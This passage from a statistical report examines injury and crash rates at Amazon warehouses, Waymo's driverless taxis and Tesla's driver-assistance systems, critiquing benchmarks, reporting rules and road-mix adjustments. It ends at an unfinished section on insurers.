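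According to the Strategic Organizing Center, Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.2 injuries per 100 workers in 2024, compared with 3.7 at other companies' warehouses. The rates for serious injuries, using the same definition as Reveal's, were 5.9 and 3.0. The Strategic Organizing Center's *‘Get back to work’* also reports that Amazon employed 39% of US warehouse workers that year and accounted for 56% of the industry's serious injuries.

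Some of the centre's other figures are weaker evidence. It stresses that 38% of Amazon's workers were at facilities where the injury rate rose between 2023 and 2024, even though the overall rate fell by 7%. An average facility had only about 33 injuries a year, so even if every facility had become 7% safer, chance would have raised the recorded rate at nearly four in ten of them. The centre also reports that the number of serious injuries rose by about a third in the week of Prime Day in July 2024, from 770 to 1,032. People work longer hours that week, so the rate per hour rose by less. However, internal Amazon reports that the committee reviewed show that such weeks have the highest injury rates.

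Amazon reported in March 2026 that the recordable rate at its US warehouses fell by 16% in 2025, while the lost-time rate did not change. A 16% fall from the centre's 2024 figure of 6.2 would give a rate of about 5.2, still some 40% above the other warehouses' 2024 rate. In 2021 Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025. The centre calculates that this meant reaching 3.3 across Amazon's warehouse and delivery sites, where the rate was 6.0 in 2024. Falls of 16% in warehousing and 19% in courier work would bring that rate to about 5.0.

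Injuries fell while Amazon's fleet grew from about 750,000 robots in late 2023 to more than a million by October 2026. But Amazon says it has spent more than $2.5 billion on safety since 2019, including on training and better workstations as well as robots, and its 2025 figures don't separate robotic sites from the rest. To update its comparison for 2022, Amazon would need to publish which sites had robots each year, so that outsiders could match them with the injuries and hours it already reports to OSHA.

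## Driverless taxis: Waymo's crash figures and the outside check

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. They are Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without human supervision within set limits, such as one part of a city. Unlike Amazon, whose public filings let outsiders calculate its injury rates but not its output, Waymo publishes both its driverless mileage and its crashes. Outsiders can therefore calculate its crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers.

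Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. For each kind of crash, the company gives the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided compared with human drivers. Readers can use those two figures to calculate how many crashes Waymo's cars had and how many human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance.

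| Kind of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's count | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Although there were only three serious crashes, chance alone can't explain the gap. The exact 95% confidence limits for a count of 3 are 0.6 and 8.8, which puts the reduction between 85 and 99%. The reductions have also been stable. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) gives 92%, 83% and 82%, and Waymo (2026) gave 94%, 82% and 82% at 220 million miles.

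Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that its taxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". The claim holds for serious injuries, where the human rate is about 20 times Waymo's. For airbag deployments and for injuries of any kind, the human rate is only about five and a half times Waymo's.

### Where the crashes, the miles and the benchmark come from

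Waymo takes its crash data from reports it must file under the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issued in 2021. The order covers crashes in which an automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a typical report from June 2026. A speeding SUV crossed two lanes in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and hit a Waymo waiting at a red light. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo wrote the account, and the published version omits the exact place and date.

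Most of the collisions Waymo reports are minor. In 41% of all its reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely report such contact to the police, so a raw count of Waymo's reports can't be compared with police records.

Waymo counts its own miles, and no federal rule requires it to publish them. The benchmark for human drivers combines state records of police-reported crashes with public estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. For both its own cars and human drivers, Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower figure would overstate its cars' danger relative to human drivers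 by a factor of about 1.7.

One of Waymo's two adjustments to the human crash rate accounts for unreported injury crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police-reported injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks this way, although some of those crashes probably go unreported too.

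Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there. The same reweighting would make the North and South warehouses comparable. Waymo can't adjust for time of day this way, because the public mileage data are annual averages.

The serious-injury count can also lag behind events, because Waymo includes a crash only when a police report confirms an incapacitating injury or a death, and it marks the case as unknown until it obtains the report. Its Phoenix figures work out to one such crash, probably the one that killed a motorcyclist in nearby Tempe in 2025. If so, the count doesn't include the Scottsdale crash. Adding it would lower the overall reduction from 95% to 93%.

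### Studies that Waymo's researchers wrote

The method comes from papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The largest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Six Waymo researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, wrote it. Peer reviewers checked whether the method was sound and the conclusions followed, but they don't normally audit a company's mileage.

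The paper divides crashes by type, and Waymo has since updated the results. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. That difference accounts for 46% of the injury crashes Waymo says it avoided. The smallest gain was in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

Waymo also worked with Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, to compare its liability claims with those of human drivers. A claim usually succeeds only if the insured party bears some responsibility, so claims come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do. They also don't depend on whether anyone called the police. The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found that Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. The next covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage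 claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims.

The larger study also compared Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car. The reductions were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's newer vehicles explain little of the gap. Luigi Di Lillo of Swiss Re is the first author of both studies. Four of the larger study's six authors, Tilia Gode, John Scanlon, Ruoshu Chen and Trent Victor, also wrote papers on Waymo's crash data. Quartz notes that critics want more independent evaluations because much of the evidence comes from the company or its partners.

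### The insurance institute's recount

Three researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit backed by the insurance industry, published an outside check in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the same federal reports but sorts them independently and applies no multiplier for crashes that people fail to report.

| Stage | Number left |
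|---|---|
| Reports filed by all companies, July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing repeat reports | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would, or might, report to the police | 159 |
| Of those, crashes involving a Waymo | 89 |
| Of those, crashes with no human driver in the Waymo | 64 |

Many incidents had more than one report because companies filed updates or two companies had to report the same event. General Motors, for example, filed its own copy of each report from Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned. The researchers then removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm touching a car. They removed two more that had no usable description.

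The researchers then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the 736 crashes to the police if the car had carried no costly sensors and no company name. They always answered yes if an airbag had deployed, and usually answered no if someone complained of pain but left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and counted both groups, which made up 22% of the total.

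Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in 49.96 million miles without a driver in that period, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

By the square-root rule, a count of 64 has a range of roughly 48 to 80. Dividing by the miles and the human rate gives a reduction of roughly 61 to 76%. Teoh and colleagues used a method better suited to ratios and got 60 to 75%.

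Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that Waymo's 50 million miles are too small a sample to compare with 222 billion miles of human driving. But the precision of a ratio depends almost entirely on the smaller count. The standard error here is √(1/64 + 1/901,525), or 0.125, and it would still be 0.125 if the human drivers had driven a thousand times as far.

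The judgment about which crashes to count matters far more. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes. Counting all 372 gives 7.4 per million miles, 83% more than human drivers, because the human rate comes from police records, which leave out most minor bumps. Counting only the 25 that the researchers were sure about gives 0.5 per million miles, 88% fewer. Waymo would match the human rate only if 203 of its crashes were reportable. Even if that included all 64 crashes the researchers did not reject, the researchers would have to be wrong about 139 of the 308 they did reject, which is unlikely.

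Teoh and colleagues also checked their judgments against mentions of the police in the reports. Companies noted police involvement in 68% of the crashes judged reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. Teoh and colleagues suggest that they may therefore have counted more crashes than people would really report. The numbers don't support that, because the last group is so large that the three shares add up to about 180 crashes across all companies, more than the 159 counted. If the same shares held for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 crashes, and the reduction would be 59%. Police can attend without filing a crash report, so 59% is probably too low.

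IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, based on 14 Waymo crashes. Another seven were of unknown severity, and if all of them had caused injuries, the reduction would be 72%. A Waymo spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record*, 2026) that the study "confirms our previous peer-reviewed analyses". The study does support the direction of those analyses, but the near match between its 81% and Waymo's 82% is partly luck, since IIHS counted far fewer injury crashes on both sides of the comparison.

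### Why San Francisco looks so different from Phoenix

The overall figure hides wide differences between cities. The ranges in this table use the exact limits for each count of Waymo crashes.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference | Range from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66 to 84% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37 to 89% lower |
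| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4 to 58% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |

Waymo had driven only about half a million driverless miles in Austin, so we can learn almost nothing from its result there. The results for Phoenix and San Francisco differ by more than chance is likely to explain. Waymo's rates in the two cities are fairly close, so most of the difference comes from the rate for human drivers, which is about half as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

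Some of that is due to reporting rules. Arizona's threshold for a police crash report is $300 of damage and California's is $1,000, so Phoenix's police records probably include more minor crashes. The estimate of miles driven around San Francisco also jumped by 29% in 2024, which lowers the human crash rate there. Teoh and colleagues suspect the jump may be a data error.

Geography probably matters more. Waymo drove mostly in the city of San Francisco, while the human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs. The human injury rates that Waymo and IIHS used show how much this matters. Multiplying Waymo's benchmark by 0.68 removes its correction for unreported crashes:

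| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Same, without the correction | IIHS's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two benchmarks agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, even though they cover different years. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high as IIHS's, most likely because Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive. IIHS may also have missed some human crashes because California's crash records lack some map coordinates. If the human rate for all police-reported crashes were 3.6 times as high where Waymo drives, the 35% reduction in San Francisco would become about 82%. Waymo's benchmark matches its routes better, but IIHS's is simpler and doesn't rely on a method that Waymo's researchers chose. The true reduction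 in San Francisco probably lies between 35% and 82%.

The mix of cities hardly affects the overall result. Phoenix accounted for 56% of Waymo's miles and 43% of the human miles. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's miles there gives 192 expected crashes, which lowers the reduction from 68% to 67%.

### How independent the check is

IIHS chose the measure, did the analysis and paid for the work. Data on human drivers' crashes and mileage came from government records, but Waymo supplied its own mileage and wrote the crash descriptions that the researchers judged. The study is therefore independent in most respects, but not in its data on Waymo.

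The result would reverse only if Waymo had overstated its mileage more than threefold, since at the human rate 64 crashes correspond to 15.8 million miles. A smaller overstatement is harder to rule out. If the true figure were 40 million miles, the reduction would be 61%.

Leaving out a crash is riskier for a company, because the order is compulsory and the other driver, a hospital or the police may have a record. Even so, Cruise failed to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian, which led to a consent order with NHTSA in 2024. One-sided descriptions are a greater concern than missing reports. IIHS judged Waymo's driverless car the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in another five. A journalist who read 38 reports of more serious Waymo crashes for Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* found one that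 was clearly the car's fault and three that might have been. Both judgments relied on Waymo's account of events, although the cars' cameras and sensors presumably hold better evidence.

The institute and Waymo also have personal links. Teoh and Kidd helped write the RAVE checklist for such comparisons with several researchers who co-wrote Waymo's studies, and Waymo's safety page includes praise from an IIHS executive. Nothing suggests that these links affected the result. The institute also pressed for changes that would reduce its reliance on Waymo, including compulsory mileage reports from every company.

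### Empty cars and rear-end crashes

Hawkins describes a February 2026 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee in which the lobby group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety criticised Waymo's figures. The group calculated that 45% of the crashes Waymo reports involved no passengers. An empty robotaxi has no occupants to injure, so its injury rate will be lower even if it drives no better.

IIHS's data show that Waymo's driverless crashes were less likely to injure anyone when the car was empty. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone aboard. Waymo accepts that empty cars account for part of the reported benefit, but says it also counts injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles.

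If all 64 cars had carried someone and had crashes as harmful as those of the occupied cars, about 29 would have caused more than property damage, instead of 21. Raising the 14 known injury crashes in proportion gives about 19, which lowers the reduction in injury crashes from 81% to 74%. Empty cars explain a modest part of the gap. They affect the airbag figures less, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

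*NEW STUDY*, an Open Plans release about a report it produced with Hunter College in New York, estimates that a Waymo in California drives 1.71 miles for each mile it carries a passenger. If that held in all four cities, Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles would become 2.19 per million miles with a passenger. A person who drives alone to work has no empty miles, so the human rate stays at 4.06 and Waymo's reduction shrinks from 68% to 46%. New York's Uber and Lyft drivers cover 1.49 miles for each mile with a passenger. If drivers like them crashed at the average human rate per mile, replacing them with Waymos would cut crashes per mile with a passenger by 64%.

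Waymo argues that extra traffic could cancel its benefit only if total mileage rose by more than 80%. This understates Waymo's case, because a car that crashes at 18% of the human rate would have to drive more than five times as many miles as the cars it replaced before crashes increased. At IIHS's ratio of 0.32, it would have to drive just over three times as many.

IIHS classified 30% of Waymo's 64 crashes as front-to-rear, about the same as the 31% among human drivers. Across all companies, the share was 36% of 736 crashes. The Advocates group said that about 80% of Waymo's crashes were rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for human drivers, which might suggest that the cars brake in ways that surprise people behind them. The group's figure for Waymo may be higher because it counted every contact with the back of a car, however minor.

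Even a high share of rear-end crashes wouldn't prove a high rate, because a car that avoids most other crashes will have a larger share of the ones it can't avoid. Front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, against an expected 17%, but there were about half as many of them as human drivers would have had. If Waymos provoked rear-end crashes, other vehicles should hit them from behind more often per mile. IIHS found that this happened 40% less often, with a range from 65% less to 3% more. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often.

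Crash counts leave out harms that don't involve a collision. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) lists Waymos passing school buses, blocking emergency vehicles and stopping in bike lanes. In March 2026, according to Hawkins, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

### Professional drivers as the benchmark

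Waymo and IIHS both compare Waymo's cars with all drivers, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That comparison is suitable for judging whether replacing an average driver would reduce crashes. But robotaxis mostly compete with professional drivers, and the Hunter College and Open Plans researchers compared Waymo's national record with New York's for-hire vehicles instead. They found that Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile, but 1.5 times the rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

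The second result depends on very few crashes. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, points out that one crash in San Francisco is a third of the statistical case, which implies three in all. In that crash, a speeding Tesla hit a line of cars at a red light, and one of those cars bumped an empty, stationary Waymo. With three crashes, the ratio of 1.5 could range from about 0.3 to 4.4 by chance alone, so the data are consistent with Waymo being much safer or much more dangerous than New York's professional drivers.

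The benchmark is also questionable. The release says New York's for-hire vehicles are 14 times safer than the average driver, which is hard to believe. City Journal argues that the figures for the two groups come from different kinds of sources. If the for-hire records miss some serious injuries, Waymo's ratio is too high. Kelly McGuinness, who co-wrote the report, told Gothamist that Waymo's safety claims "are thin because they just haven't driven enough". The same shortage of miles weakens her report's finding about severe crashes.

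### Cruise and Zoox: crashes without miles

IIHS also judged 50 crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, another robotaxi company, to be police-reportable or possibly so, but it could not calculate crash rates for either company. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies must report their crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo releases its driverless mileage.

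Crash counts don't show how safe the cars are unless we also know how far they drove. Cruise had 41 crashes with nobody at the wheel. That would be 8.2 per million miles if the cars had driven 5 million miles, twice the human rate across the four cities, but about 2 per million if they had driven 20 million, half the human rate. Cruise worked mostly in San Francisco, where the human rate was lower, so it would have needed about 17 million miles to match drivers there.

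Cruise's crashes were reportable more often than Waymo's (35% against 18%). This comparison doesn't require mileage data, but it doesn't measure how often the cars crashed, and having fewer trivial bumps would also raise a company's percentage. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023. Tesla's crash figures mostly concern cars that a human supervises, so they can't replace Cruise's in the comparison.

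### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Deaths are so rare that a good record on injuries can exist long before anyone can measure a death rate. Suppose a system has driven a long way without a fatal crash. If its true rate would produce λ deaths over that distance, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing none as e^(−λ). That chance falls to 5% when λ is 3. A record with no deaths therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate higher than three divided by the miles driven. (The limit of 3.7 in the CDC's table is higher because it belongs to a two-sided range.)

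To show that a system has a lower death rate than human drivers, the distance it drives without a death must therefore be at least three divided by the human death rate per mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, did this calculation in 2016. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the system would need to drive 275 million miles without a death.

Waymo's 271 million miles come close to that distance, and its driverless cars have been involved in two known fatal crashes. The San Francisco crash of January 19, 2025 killed a passenger in another car. According to Shaban, it was the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and the Waymo was not blamed. Boing Boing (2025) describes the other crash, in Tempe on September 14, 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a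 pedestrian, then another vehicle struck and killed him, and its driver fled.

There have been at least two fatal crashes, so Waymo's own count of three crashes with a serious injury or worse by June 2026 leaves room for one more. On November 16, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported a crash with two Waymos that left one person with life-threatening injuries.

With two events instead of none, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of events rises from 3 to about 6.3, so at RAND's rate Waymo would need about 580 million miles. RAND's rate counts people killed on all roads, while Waymo's record counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes on city streets. IIHS's human data are a closer match, with 4,895 involvements in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo would need 136 million miles with no fatal crashes, or 286 million with two.

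| Benchmark | Miles needed with no fatal crash | Miles needed with two |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths per mile, as RAND used | 275 million | 580 million |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes on local streets, from IIHS's data | 136 million | 286 million |

The IIHS study recorded no deaths, but its data ended 19 days before the San Francisco crash. Human drivers would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over the study's 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of being in none. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, they would have been in about six. If Waymo's cars have been in exactly two, cars no safer than human drivers would do at least that well by chance about 6% of the time. That is encouraging, but it falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

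Excluding both crashes because other drivers caused them would mean excluding blameless human drivers from the benchmark too. If half of the human drivers were blameless, the human rate would halve, and a record of no deaths would need about 272 million miles, almost exactly the distance Waymo had driven by June. The conclusion would still depend on Waymo having caused none of the deaths and on a guess about how often human drivers are at fault.

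Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that judging Waymo's death rate would take a billion miles. Waymo says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately, and The New Republic reports that the company has backed away from a claim that it is already reducing fatalities. Waymo added about 51 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace it would reach a billion in early 2030, or sooner if the fleet grows. Those miles would span many versions of the software, so their average death rate might not describe the cars then on the road.

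## Driver assistance: miles per crash and who drives where

Tesla owners drove 29 million miles a day with the company's driver assistance switched on in late April 2026, Electrek reported. At that rate, they cover in under ten days the 271 million miles that Waymo took years to drive with nobody at the wheel. Tesla's two systems are Autopilot, which steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car in front, mostly on motorways, and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also makes turns, handles traffic lights and drives on town streets. Both are Level 2 systems, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. A crash rate for either one therefore measures the driver and the system together, on the roads where the driver chose to use it.

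### What Tesla claims and what it counts

Tesla's US figures in July 2026 were one major collision every 5.5 million miles with FSD on, and one every 2.2 million miles when people drove Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, according to IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026). Tesla's figure for the average US vehicle was 660,000 miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). Teslas using FSD therefore went 8.3 times as far between major collisions as the average vehicle, but only 2.5 times as far as Teslas that people drove with active safety features. Tesla's chief financial officer reportedly made a claim closer to the larger ratio, saying that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than a human-driven one, according to a letter from two US senators that Senator Markey's office (2026) published.

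For its own cars, Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys, and as minor if none deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If FSD was on at any point in the five seconds before a crash, Tesla counts it as an FSD crash.

The US average is based on a different kind of crash. Tesla divides all the miles that Americans drive by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. If one car runs into another and only the first car fires its airbags and needs a tow, the federal estimate includes both vehicles, while Tesla's rule would count one. Tesla says it chose the tow-away data because a broader federal sample consists mostly of crashes that only damage property. It also points to unreported crashes, though these probably matter less among crashes serious enough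 to need a tow.

The senators argue that Tesla could have used a separate federal category for airbag crashes. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* summarises a Reuters investigation that consulted 11 traffic-safety researchers, and puts the inflation in Tesla's statistics at a factor of three. If that factor applies to the 8.3-fold lead, the lead shrinks to about 2.8-fold, close to the 2.5 from Tesla's comparison within its own fleet.

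Tesla also publishes separate US averages for motorways and other roads. The federal data have no matching split, so Tesla takes the proportions from its own manually driven cars. The averages are therefore not an independent check on how FSD performs on each kind of road.

### How a change of categories widened the lead

Tesla's quarterly Autopilot reports, which began in 2018, gave miles per crash for three kinds of driving: with Autopilot, without it but with active safety features, and with neither. In 2021 Tesla merged the two categories without Autopilot, and in January 2023 it revised the figures for earlier quarters to match. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compares the old and new versions using archived copies of Tesla's website.

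Autopilot's crash rate changed by between -11% and +13%, depending on the quarter. Tesla said it had found duplicate records and crashes in which no restraint had deployed. The rate for the merged category, which covers all driving without Autopilot, is harder to explain. These Teslas had previously averaged 48.7 crashes per 100 million miles with the safety features and 69.7 without them, but the merged rate was 71.3, higher than either. Researchers who inspected cars at dealers' service departments had found 93% of front crash prevention systems switched on, so the merged rate should have been close to 48.7.

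Over the 11 quarters covered by both Tesla's old reports and its new ones, Autopilot's crash rate was 43% below that of ordinary Tesla driving in the old reports and 62% below in the new ones. Goodall could not tell whether Tesla had left out data or classified the safety features in some unusual way.

Later figures raise the same doubt. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. The FSD page gives 2.2 million miles per crash for people driving Teslas with active safety features. Tesla's older method, according to the company's description in InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021*, also counted crashes in which an airbag or other restraint deployed. If the 2.2 million figure is right, Teslas went about three times as far per crash with Autopilot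 as without it, rather than six times.

Tesla's FSD page, launched in November 2025, is more useful because it gives collision counts and miles driven as well as averages. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reported that the page initially listed 715 major collisions over more than 3.6 billion miles.

### Easy roads

Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than town streets because they have no junctions, pedestrians or parked cars. Suppose people crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in towns, and drive the same number of miles on each. Their average is 2.5 crashes per million miles. A system that works only on motorways, and is as safe there as a person, crashes once per million miles. It looks 60% safer than the average, and its maker could truthfully advertise 2.5 times as many miles per crash, although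 it has prevented no crashes. Even a system that crashed twice as often as people do on motorways would look 20% safer.

Autopilot's miles per crash are hard to compare with those of other driving because drivers use it mostly on faster roads. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) takes its road mix from an MIT study that followed 25 Teslas with Autopilot. Drivers in that study did 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, against 30% of their other miles. The paper takes the relative danger of each type of road from a separate study that recorded 3,500 American drivers, who had 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off the motorway as on it.

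If the crash risk of a motorway mile is set at 1 and that of any other mile at 2.01, the average risk is 1.07 for Autopilot's mix of roads (0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01) and 1.71 for ordinary Tesla driving. Autopilot's crash rate would therefore have been 37% lower even if it were no safer than a person. The actual rate was 43% lower, but only 10% lower after adjusting for road mix. In two of the 11 quarters, Autopilot did worse than ordinary driving.

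The result depends heavily on the 2.01 ratio. Tesla's later data for cars that people drove themselves, described below, give 0.21 major crashes per million miles on motorways and 0.75 elsewhere, a ratio of 3.5. With that ratio, Goodall's method would give Autopilot 15% more crashes than ordinary driving if people do 46% of their manual miles on motorways (Tesla's 2025 figure), and 34% more if they do 30%. The years and road categories don't match well enough to treat this as a finding about Autopilot, but the 10% advantage is too uncertain to count as a measured benefit.

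### FSD on the same roads as people

Tesla has published enough data on FSD to make the adjustment directly. Its *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, gives major crashes and miles by road type in North America from January to October 2025. Tesla says it spent months auditing the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

FSD had 382 major crashes in 1.91 billion miles. Unadjusted, that is 61% fewer per mile than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. But 63% of FSD's miles were on motorways, compared with 46% of the manual miles. To adjust for this, the table applies the manual crash rate on each kind of road to FSD's miles on that kind of road.

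| Type of road | Major crashes with FSD | Expected at the manual rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 142 | 257 | 45% |
| Other main through roads | 29 | 92 | 69% |
| Busier town roads | 162 | 321 | 50% |
| Local streets | 49 | 82 | 40% |

The expected total is about 750, so the reduction is 49% instead of 61%. The mix of roads explains part of FSD's lead, but a large gap remains on every type of road, and chance can't explain it.

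Other differences between FSD and manual driving might explain the reduction in crashes. Tesla says it can't adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of each situation, and describes the results as associations, not proof that FSD causes the reduction. If people switch FSD off in heavy rain or at an awkward junction, they drive the hardest miles themselves. The FSD figures also cover only cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, while the manual figures appear to include older cars.

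Tesla's figures for Europe show the same effect of road mix. Between April 10 and July 26, 2026, FSD had no motorway collisions in 26.0 million miles across five countries, while manually driven Teslas had 88 in 266.8 million, according to EVwire (2026). At the manual rate, FSD would have had 8.6 collisions, so its record is unlikely to be luck. On other roads FSD had six collisions, and Tesla called it 2.8 times as safe as manual driving, which implies about 17 expected collisions. Across both road types, FSD had six collisions where about 25 would be expected, which makes it 4.2 times as safe. Tesla advertised more than 5.2 times, according to IT之家. A difference in road mix would explain the gap, since FSD did 64% of its European distance on motorways.

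A change in road mix can also make a system look worse over time, even if it drives as well as before. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by the Tesla critic Brad Munchen, notes that the share of FSD miles driven off motorways rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports. At the crash rates in the table, that shift alone would cut FSD's miles per major crash by about 6%.

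### Newer cars, older drivers and late takeovers

By Tesla's own figures, a Tesla driven by a person already goes 3.3 times as far between major crashes as the average US vehicle, so FSD doesn't account for that part of its 8.3-fold lead. Some of the 3.3-fold gap comes from counting airbag crashes for Teslas but tow-away crashes for the average vehicle. Some comes from the cars, because the average vehicle on North American roads is 12.6 years old and has few modern safety features. Teslas without active safety features, mostly early Model S and Model X cars, go 855,000 miles between major crashes, not much further than the US average.

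Crash rates also depend on who is driving. Goodall used a 2018 survey of 424 Tesla owners, in which people aged 16 to 24 made up 0.7% of owners, compared with 12% of licensed US drivers. That age group crashes about twice as often as the average driver, and adjusting for owners' ages raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. Age differences affect any comparison of Teslas with the whole country, but have little effect on a comparison of Autopilot with other Tesla driving, because the same people do both.

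The last distortion comes from how Tesla counts crashes that follow a takeover. It attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was engaged within five seconds of impact. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel eight seconds before hitting it, Tesla would count the crash as manual, which improves FSD's record and worsens the drivers'. The federal reporting order uses 30 seconds. If, hypothetically, 100 extra major crashes in 2025 had followed a takeover between five and 30 seconds earlier, FSD's 49% reduction would shrink to 36%. But a 30-second window also includes crashes that drivers caused themselves after taking over to leave a motorway, so the fairest cut-off is probably somewhere in between.

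Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* credits Tesla with counting crashes regardless of blame, but lists many threats to the figures' validity. The senators cite his observation that Tesla's automatic count may miss some of the worst crashes, those violent enough to destroy a car's communications.

A driver who takes over can also prevent a crash, and crash counts leave out those cases. Tesla's figures can therefore support a claim that an attentive driver with FSD crashes less than a driver alone, but they are weak evidence of how often FSD would crash if nobody were watching.

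### What insurers found

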